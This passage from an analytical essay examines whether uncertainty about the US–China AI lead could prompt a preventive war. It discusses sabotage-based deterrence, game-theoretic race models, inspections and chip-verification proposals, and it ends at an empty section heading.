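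The leading developer may not know the answer either. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do, and the December findings came from such tests. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of another model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. If a company doesn't know how well its own model can attack computers, it can hardly tell its government how the model would affect a war.

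### Which kinds of uncertainty apply

Uncertainty about the military value of AI is therefore mostly shared, and so is uncertainty about the future of AI research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but no one, including Anthropic, has seen what happens if it continues.

The strength of unreleased models, the redacted evidence and the cryptographic methods are all private information. Unlike in the earlier examples, companies hold this information, and their own governments may not have all of it. Washington can't see Moonshot's or DeepSeek's unreleased work any better than Beijing can see Anthropic's.

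Military use is the part of AI progress that most resembles hidden arming. A missile programme needs its own sites and factories, whereas a government can move an existing model onto a classified network without building anything new. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the chance of detecting such a move may be very low. A large new data centre is much easier to detect, but it looks the same whether its owner means to serve customers or an army.

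Even people with good data are uncertain about timing. By scaling01's estimates, a Chinese company could match Mythos Preview about six and a half to 12 and a half months after its launch, and by then American companies will have better models.

In the earlier examples, it was at least clear which state was rising. With AI, Epoch's index shows American models staying ahead indefinitely, while the trend on the Artificial Analysis index had Chinese models passing them in late 2027. If Chinese leaders believed the first and American leaders believed the second, each group would think its own country was declining.

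## Whether mistaken beliefs about an AI lead could cause a war

No country has ever gone to war to stop a rival from building advanced AI. The argument that one might do so by mistake has five premises:

1. A state's leaders believe that advanced AI will shift power greatly.
2. They believe that a rival is about to secure that gain.
3. They cannot check this belief, so it may be wrong.
4. They think an attack would stop the shift for long enough.
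5. They think an attack would cost less than waiting, catching up or bargaining.

Leaders who could check their beliefs might still attack, but they would be acting on accurate information. If any of the other four premises is false, leaders have no reason to attack.

Most writing on the subject concerns AI systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence would do it far better. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

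### Whether leaders expect a large shift in power

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so a shift large enough to justify a war between them would probably have to weaken one side's ability to retaliate. Patell and Guest discuss the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", in which a state can get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. Some analysts worry that AI could give a state this advantage by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect.

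Fearon argued against this in a 2025 essay, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it affects a war. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack on a whole arsenal could miss dozens of warheads. For example, if an attack disabled 95 per cent of 600 warheads, 30 would remain.

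The political scientist Karl Mueller has replied that a belief can cause a war whether or not it is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Patell and Guest likewise think the risk of a preventive attack on the United States may rise if its adversaries see American AI as a severe enough threat, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible.

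Mueller's point is correct, but the facts still matter. The officers who run a nuclear force know better than anyone how hard it would be to destroy, and they can follow Fearon's reasoning. If Fearon is right, a government would reach the dangerous belief only if it ignored its own experts or if they were too pessimistic. It is quite possible for experts to be too pessimistic, as the German General Staff was before 1914.

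The evidence about what leaders now believe is mixed. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But politicians can say such things to raise money or beat a domestic opponent without believing them firmly enough to risk a war. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in terms of a sudden strategic defeat. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

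### Whether they think a rival is about to pull ahead

Even leaders who expect AI to transform warfare have no reason to attack until they believe that a particular rival is close to gaining that advantage. Since much of the evidence is inside companies, they could overestimate or understate a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of a false alarm, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is pulling ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the opposite error, American agencies fail to notice a powerful new way of building models and do nothing.

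A government may also misjudge who controls a rival country's AI. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These writers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. A government that assumes this will count every unreleased commercial model as a military asset, even if the other country's army has never used it.

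Political scientists disagree about whether such doubt is dangerous. The essays that Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* differ on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Sarah Kreps argues in her essay, *Racing toward Clarity*, that the long ambiguous period is the most dangerous, and therefore considers how faster development could make the world more stable.

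The opposing view is that leaders avoid great risks when they don't know how large or how near a threat is. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete experience of it. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Some historical evidence supports this view. Dong found that large expected shifts in power raised the risk of war less when they were more uncertain, and Bas and Coe found that states rarely attacked nuclear programmes that seemed far from success.

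The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a long period can be dangerous even if each year of it is fairly safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each ambiguous year carries a 1 per cent chance of war and each year of an open race carries 4 per cent. Fifteen ambiguous years would then bring a 14 per cent chance of war, compared with about 12 per cent for a three-year race. Kreps could therefore be right about the total danger while her opponents are right about how leaders behave in any given year.

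Ending the ambiguity might not help. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's best AI systems were evidently improving themselves at an accelerating rate. As in the earlier examples of learning, clear evidence would calm a government that had overestimated the threat and alarm one that had underestimated it.

Mistaken beliefs can also prevent war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing towards superintelligence runs a significant risk of war unless its rivals fail to grasp the stakes, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to catch up will therefore put off an attack. This makes comparisons that overstate how close Chinese models are to American ones less harmful than they look, at least until the error is discovered.

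Mistaken beliefs could also lead to war even if neither side feared decline. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, so each side may reach a different conclusion about who is stronger. Two governments could then go to war because both expected to win, as in Fearon's account of private information. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its military computer systems.

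### Whether an attack would stop the shift

Israel could set back Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981 by destroying one reactor, but an AI programme has no single plant of that kind. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The attacked country would also keep its researchers and their knowledge, and copies of its models might survive elsewhere.

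Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the argument that an attack could work. The computing power for the most advanced AI is still concentrated in fairly few places, and hiding or protecting it would take a lot of money and a long time, during which the follower might catch up. Delaney also mentions sabotage that leaves a rival unsure whether it can trust its own models. This could reduce the models' military value without destroying anything, because a general is unlikely to rely on a system that an enemy may have altered.

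A declining state may have a reason to sabotage a rival's AI projects before the rival learns to protect them, much as Israel had a reason to strike before Iraq's programme became harder to destroy. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that threats of sabotage would slow AI progress but probably wouldn't halt it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against secret interference, a government that still wanted to stop them would have to threaten open military strikes, which the two researchers consider dangerously unstable.

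### Whether an attack would cost less than the alternatives

The destruction a nuclear war would cause is the best reason to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other over AI. A 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examines the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues, citing this paper, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work with colleagues at the lowest end of the range and the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, described below, at the highest.

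Katzke and Futerman are more worried because the attacker might expect the war to stay small. A government may risk a limited attack rather than accept permanent insecurity if it thinks the attack can erase its rival's lead and the rival will hold back for fear of a nuclear exchange. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who reason like this could be wrong about the cost of war as well as about the AI lead. Misjudging the cost may matter more, just as the worst American errors over Iraq probably concerned the cost of the war.

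The declining state can also try to catch up. Delaney notes that a follower may expect to copy the leader's advances quickly or steal its models, in which case the leader never gains enough to justify an attack. A country with far fewer chips may doubt that it can catch up this way, because it could be unable to run many copies of a stolen model. American export controls on chips therefore have opposite effects on the risk of war. They slow China's progress but also make catching up a less attractive alternative to an attack.

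Bargaining is the remaining alternative, and Delaney thinks both sides would gain a lot from it. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack the United States, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI development in return for American limits. The obstacle is again the commitment problem, though Patell and Guest think this problem is less hopeless when the rival is unsure. A rival needs less reassurance to stay at peace if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would misuse it. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, an American promise of restraint needs to hold only until then.

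An attack on AI projects seems more likely during a war that has started for another reason. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China might fight over its status regardless of AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war, and Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting over the island. Most attacks on nuclear programmes also took place during existing wars. In such a war, a mistaken belief about the AI lead would not be the original cause, but it might explain why the fighting spread or became hard to stop.

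### Deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that seems likely to produce a monopoly on superintelligence, by means ranging from secret interference to open strikes. If every government knows this, they argue, none will try to race ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

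Mazarr thinks the analogy to nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear deterrence held because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by going first. Under the new proposal, states threaten to attack a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence, since there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Each side would examine the other's work with near-paranoid intensity and have many chances to make a mistake.

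AI Frontiers develops this objection by showing how much the proposal depends on observing a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to that progress, the work is spread over many companies and sites, and a breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to respond. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, because the methods that reveal how far a rival has got can also be used to steal its secrets. Each government might then expect the other to attack if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, and decide to attack first. This adds a first-strike advantage to the fear of decline, so a state might attack even if it knew its rival's lead was small.

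Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that it would be hard to tell who was responsible for sabotage. This could also lead a government that expects sabotage to blame its rival for an accident, since large computing projects sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons.

The proposal anticipates part of the problem. It suggests that states find ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, count on espionage being fairly easy, and eventually use AI to help verify what rivals are doing. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful task is to make that situation more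 stable.

Delaney, drawing partly on this reply, gives further answers to the objection. A threat can deter even when the line that triggers it is unclear. No one knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if there were no such risk. A state can also begin with minor sabotage, which shows its rival where the line is and leaves time to negotiate. And China may see American progress better than critics assume, because American AI companies have weak security.

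These answers deal with doubt about how a state will respond, but not about what its rival has done. A NATO country can see the aircraft on radar, but it may have no comparable evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, a threat to attack keeps the peace only if detection is likely enough. If a dangerous AI project is unlikely to be detected, the threat will not prevent it, and the declining state may attack without having detected anything.

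Delaney estimated how likely events are to unfold as the proposal describes. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 25 per cent.

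The 25 per cent covers only cases in which the United States gives way, and the actions Delaney has in mind begin with cyberattacks, so it is not an estimate of the chance of war. The more dangerous case, in which China acts and the United States refuses to back down, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, on Delaney's figures. Many of these confrontations might still end without a war. Delaney notes that the three judgements affect one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

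### RAND's games and models

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), studies the same problem with simplified games in which the United States and China choose between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition makes cooperation easier in many games. Cooperation becomes possible once the game includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of the AI or seeing it spread to others.

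*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a milder choice, in which each country decides whether to speed up its work by taking less care over risks. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI first, and both speed up if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of haste. If the risks seem larger, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slower becomes easier to sustain.

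The two countries in this game have the same information and make the same judgements about costs and benefits, so the game can't show what happens when one country overestimates the other's lead. It does allow both to make the same mistake. If both governments overestimate the value of being first, they will race for a prize worth less than they think. Better intelligence about each other would not correct this error and might even reinforce it, because each would see the other racing and conclude that being first must be valuable.

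RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise based on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI before any American company. Their views on what a country would gain by reaching AGI first affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI development but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

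This supports the first premise, because people in the same scenario became more or less willing to take risks depending on what they believed about AI. It is much weaker evidence about the odds of war, since the participants were discussing an imaginary crisis and knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

### Three months or eighteen

The earlier models can be applied to a state that doesn't know whether its rival's AI lead is three months or eighteen. Suppose the two states are equally strong today, AI capability doubles every six months, and AI matters a lot in war (m = 1 in the earlier formula). A three-month lead makes the rival's AI 1.4 times as capable, and an eighteen-month lead makes it eight times as capable. Once the rival's armed forces have put that AI to use, the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50 per cent to 41 per cent if the lead is three months,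 or to 11 per cent if it is eighteen.

In the two-period example, a state with an even chance of winning never attacks. But in Powell's version with no last period, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, a declining state attacks when it expects a shift of more than 11 percentage points. The three-month lead brings a shift of 9 points, so a declining state that is sure of this lead should stay at peace. The eighteen-month lead brings a shift of 39 points, so a state that is sure of it should attack.

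If the state is unsure how long the lead will be, it decides based on the average shift, and attacks when it thinks the chance of an eighteen-month lead is above about 8 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would attack even though the lead is probably only three months. Nine in ten such attacks would be against a rival that the state would have left alone had it known the lead was three months. These wars would be just as unnecessary as mistaken preventive wars in the sense used for Iraq, but they differ in that the rival really is gaining strength.

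| What changes in the example | When the declining state attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance of an eighteen-month lead is above 8% |
| War destroys a quarter of the prize instead of a tenth | Chance is above 82% |
| War destroys 30 per cent of the prize or more | Never |
| AI matters only a little in war (m = 0.25) | Chance is above 85% |
| AI capability doubles every three months | Always, even if the lead is three months |
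| The shift comes in four equal steps | Never |

The expected losses from war strongly affect whether a declining state attacks. In the model, a state that expects to lose a tenth of the prize would attack on slight suspicion, while one that expects to lose a quarter would need to be nearly certain. A nuclear war would destroy far more than 30 per cent of whatever the two states were fighting over, so the model predicts restraint between nuclear powers that understand this. It predicts an attack if the declining state is convinced that the fighting would stay limited and the losses would be small.

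The last row corresponds to Mazarr's view that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, arrive in some fields long before others, and often take years to have practical effects. Each step would then be small enough for the rising state to offset with concessions. The row above shows the opposite case, in which AI improves so fast that even a short lead is intolerable and better information about its length would not prevent war.

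If the declining state expects to learn the true lead before its rival's armed forces can use the new AI, it does better to wait and fight only if the lead turns out to be eighteen months. Time to learn also favoured restraint in the earlier examples where the expected shift was large. Slow military procurement would therefore give a worried government more time to find out whether its fears are justified.

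The rising state presumably knows more about its own lead, but the declining state has no reason to believe what it says. A limit on the lead itself would work better, as in Chadefaux's bargaining over power. In this example, the declining state would remain at peace if it were sure the lead would stay below about four months. The rising state would have to let the declining state nearly catch up, and prove that it had done so.

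A limited strike would delay the rival without defeating it. Suppose it set the rival's AI back by a year while the attacker continued to progress. If the rival had been eighteen months ahead, it would still lead by six months. If it had been three months ahead, the attacker would now lead by nine. The strike would raise the attacker's later chance of winning by 22 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second, so the attacker would gain more from striking when the rival's lead was smaller and less threatening. The rival would probably see the attack as an attempt to take the lead, whatever the attacker said about self-defence. If it replied with a strike that also set the attacker back by a year, both states would have suffered damage and the gap between them would be the same as before.

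All of this assumes that the shift is permanent, which is uncertain. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two economies, one of which had a head start in AGI of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He ran thousands of simulations, randomly varying how quickly technology spreads, how much AI improves through use, and how the leader invests its gains. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of them, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the gap more extreme in the simulations where it widened. When investment could respond quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 per cent of simulations with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of those with a 24-month one.

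These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose very wide ranges for assumptions that nobody can yet measure. He also assumed that AGI could fully replace human labour, and he modelled income rather than military power. But the result suggests that a government may learn more about the long run by finding out whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress than by working out whether its rival is three or eighteen months ahead. AI progress had this effect in 96 per cent of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap.

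Sytsma also found that a follower gains more by acting early. If it responded only after the leader had become five times as rich, the strongest response prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it was. A nervous government could see this as a reason to strike before it is sure of the danger. However, the responses Sytsma simulated were measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, and even the self-reinforcing cases took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap.

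## Whether better information lowers the danger

A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may attack to be safe, so the natural remedy is to let it find out. Inspectors, satellites and published test results can make a coming power shift easier to see. But the same information can confirm that a large shift is coming, show an enemy where to strike, or lead two rivals to race harder.

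### When inspections keep the peace

Information helps most when the rising state can still choose not to arm. In the example of hidden arming, a chance of detection above 72 per cent was enough to prevent both arming and war.

Inspections can also protect a state that was never arming. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use the planned Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to steal industrial secrets. But they also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

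Better information does less to lower the danger of war when the shift will come whatever the rising state does. In an earlier example, only the rising state knew whether its rival's later chance of winning would be 0.5 or 0.2, and the rival attacked if it thought the probability of the larger shift was above one third. The table shows the chance of war with and without inspectors, assuming the inspectors never raise a false alarm.

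| Rival's initial probability of a large shift | No inspections | Inspectors detect half of large shifts | Inspectors detect all large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Accurate reports about a power shift cause wars when the rival would have stayed at peace without them, and prevent some when it would have attacked without them.

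Mediocre inspectors prevent more wars than perfect ones when the rival initially puts the probability of a large shift at 50 per cent. If they find nothing, the rival lowers its estimate to one third, which is just enough to stop it attacking, so the half of states with a large shift ahead that the inspectors miss escape war. This works only when the inspectors' skill happens to suit the rival's initial suspicion. If the rival starts at 60 per cent, the same inspectors prevent no wars, because a clean report lowers its estimate only to 43 per cent.

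### Why states refuse inspectors

Like wars, arms races are puzzling because both sides could save resources by agreeing to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state.

Suppose an agreement not to build new weapons would save a state 0.1 of the prize, but will hold only if inspectors have a 72 per cent chance of catching a violation. Inspectors who search for forbidden weapons also learn where the permitted ones are. If each 10-point increase in the chance of detection raises the rival's chance of winning a war by 1 point, the state loses about 0.07 of the prize from adequate inspections and accepts them. If each increase raises the rival's chance by 2 points, the state loses about 0.14 and refuses the inspections,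 even though it would like to stop arming.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Inspectors endanger a state when they reveal how to defeat its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström model a similar danger, in which inspectors may provoke an attack by revealing that a state has no weapons.

Governments can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like the launch pads for space rockets. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. American satellites had also improved and the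 two arsenals had become more equal, so the new difference between missiles and space rockets was probably not the only reason.

### Limiting a shift of unknown size

States can also avoid war by bargaining over power itself, as Chadefaux describes, because two states that agree to limit a shift have less need to predict it. In the two-period example, a limit that keeps the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.4 is enough for peace. But this assumes that both states know what effect a given limit will have.

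Suppose instead that a limit on missiles will leave that chance at either 0.5 or 0.3, with equal probability. If neither state will find out which until the second period, only the average of 0.4 matters and they stay at peace. If they will find out while the declining state can still attack at today's odds, it attacks if the chance is 0.3, because peace is then worth at most 1.2 and war is worth 1.3. To prevent this, the limit must be tight enough to leave the chance at 0.4 even in the worse case. The rising state can agree to such a limit because the declining state will accept a smaller share of today's prize if the limit turns out to be tighter than necessary.

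Private information is a greater obstacle. A rising state that knows which of its weapons matter will offer to give up the others. Its rival will suspect this and may reject even an honest offer.

The two states can also trade knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the trailing state in a technology race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither very large nor very small. Two governments that disagree about the size of the gap may therefore disagree about whether a pact is worth attempting.

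### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more reckless

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2024) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has some research capability and decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. If the winner has been careless, its technology may cause a disaster that harms both. The states can't attack each other, so the model shows how information affects recklessness, not war. Recklessness still matters for preventive war, because states that neglect safety to move faster also cause larger power shifts in less time.

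When both states' capabilities are public knowledge, the states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety precautions to get ahead if they learn they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is.

Suppose that the better performer always wins, that full safety lowers performance by 1 point, and that each state values its rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own. If both states know that their capabilities differ by 0.1 points, the winner causes a disaster 89 per cent of the time. With a known gap of 0.45 points, the figure is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can be fully safe and still win.

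If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state is careful because it expects to win anyway. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, the model's overall disaster risk is about 21 per cent if they are public and 8 per cent if they are private.

When luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting safety improves a close competitor's chance of winning only slightly, so close races become less reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is highly decisive. They also find that states that don't know even their own capability never run a higher risk than states that know only their own.

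They illustrate the model with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which led Eisenhower to speed up a delayed American satellite programme, and with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. The contrast fits their argument but doesn't test it, since the cases differ in many ways besides secrecy. For example, the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to race South Africa for them.

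The effect of better information also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when the two are very hostile. Learning that it is far behind could therefore calm a moderately hostile government but make a very hostile one desperate.

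*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the more worrying possibility. Pairs of participants in a simplified AI race chose between safe actions and unsafe ones that brought faster progress, and those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe ones. However, participants who acted unsafely risked a setback only for themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

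### How quickly rivals need to find out

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled how fast information must travel for competitors to slow down together. The competitors in their model are firms, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can either develop at a pace that safety research can match or go faster and risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and firms release models a year after building them. A firm that secretly speeds up would gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices. A longer delay would give it a larger lead.

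Shortening the delay helps only when the danger is moderate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms won't keep to the safe pace however well they can see each other. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to it however long the delay. Even then, each may race if it expects the other to.

Partial transparency can be worse than very little. In another model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. Each also fears that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. In one numerical case, both firms put the chance of facing a rival willing to stop at only about 8 per cent. If we read the model's rates as yearly, the average delay has these effects:

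| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | The firms may both stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| About 7 to 28 months | The firms race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | A firm willing to stop can afford to stop first |

When news travels faster, a firm loses less by carrying on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. A firm gains enough from stopping first to take the risk only when news travels very quickly. If the firms trusted each other more at the start, they would not need such fast news, so we can't judge the effect of transparency without knowing what each side already believes.

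### Why AI may be too entangled to inspect

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have used the trade-off between detection and secrecy to build a theory of which technologies states can control. According to War on the Rocks, which applies their work to AI, the two features that matter are distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

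Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces, and most states accept inspections. In the 1970s, satellites became widely used, and their civilian and military uses became hard to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, partly because inspections thorough enough to detect a violation would also have exposed military secrets.

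Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for arms control, and they place AI in it. A bank and an army can use the same model, and an inspector who examined it closely could learn the secrets of both. Even joint safety research could expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

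The evidence for this judgement is indirect. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 kinds of weapons technology but excluded components such as microprocessors, so they did not study AI chips. War on the Rocks places the computing power behind the most advanced AI somewhere between nuclear technology and biotechnology, because inspectors can find thousands of chips in one building. AI software may be in the dead zone even if the hardware isn't.

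Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel as an alternative. A cartel's members restrict who can obtain a good, which takes less intrusive monitoring than checking how every owner uses it. The AI chip industry is concentrated enough to make this plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential kind of machine. But controlling supply wouldn't show the cartel's members what the others were doing with their own chips. It could also frighten a country left outside, which would expect a lasting loss of power.

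### Verifying limits through chips and data centres

Most current proposals would have states declare their large collections of AI chips and let others check how they use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, based on the chips themselves, devices attached to them, and people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds simpler measures, such as counting chips by their unique identifiers and jointly watching the entrances to data centres. Scher and Thiergart rate both as highly feasible within two years.

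| Method | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching entrances | Whether the declared chips are still there | What the chips are doing, and chips that nobody declared |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips have run | Activity on chips whose maker or owner has tampered with them |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Prohibited work disguised as permitted work |
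| Power meters, and repeating part of the declared work | Whether that work accounts for all the computing | Code and data designed to fool the check |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | False declarations and secret sites | A small project with loyal staff |
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones |

Baker and colleagues try to reduce the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified. For example, a computer that both sides trust could repeat part of a training run and report only whether the result matched the declaration, so inspectors would never see the model. But many such devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and until there is much more research, states could probably get around those attached to or built into chips. Whistleblower programmes are available sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against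 a determined government.

All of this concerns chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure a data centre by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would match its computing power. Satellites can reliably find a site equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site equivalent to 1,000 has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and hotels, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a shipping container.

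The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could also disguise its data centres to make them harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out even hidden sites with 100,000 chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Inspectors could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

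The strictest proposal they compare would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to find. Strict limits become more necessary as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips. Suppose a treaty freezes the number of chips in each country, but the capability developers get from each chip doubles every year. After two years, the same chips would support four times as much capability. The power shift that the treaty was meant to prevent could therefore happen even if inspectors reported perfect compliance.

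Governments also can't infer much about the size of an AI lead from a limit on chips, since DeepSeek matched Grok 3 with a small fraction of the computing power. Verification would still rule out the largest secret projects, which might reassure a government that believes a dangerous model needs hundreds of thousands of chips. It would do much less to reassure a government that fears a new training method could reduce the number of chips needed.

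### What rival governments can learn in late 2026

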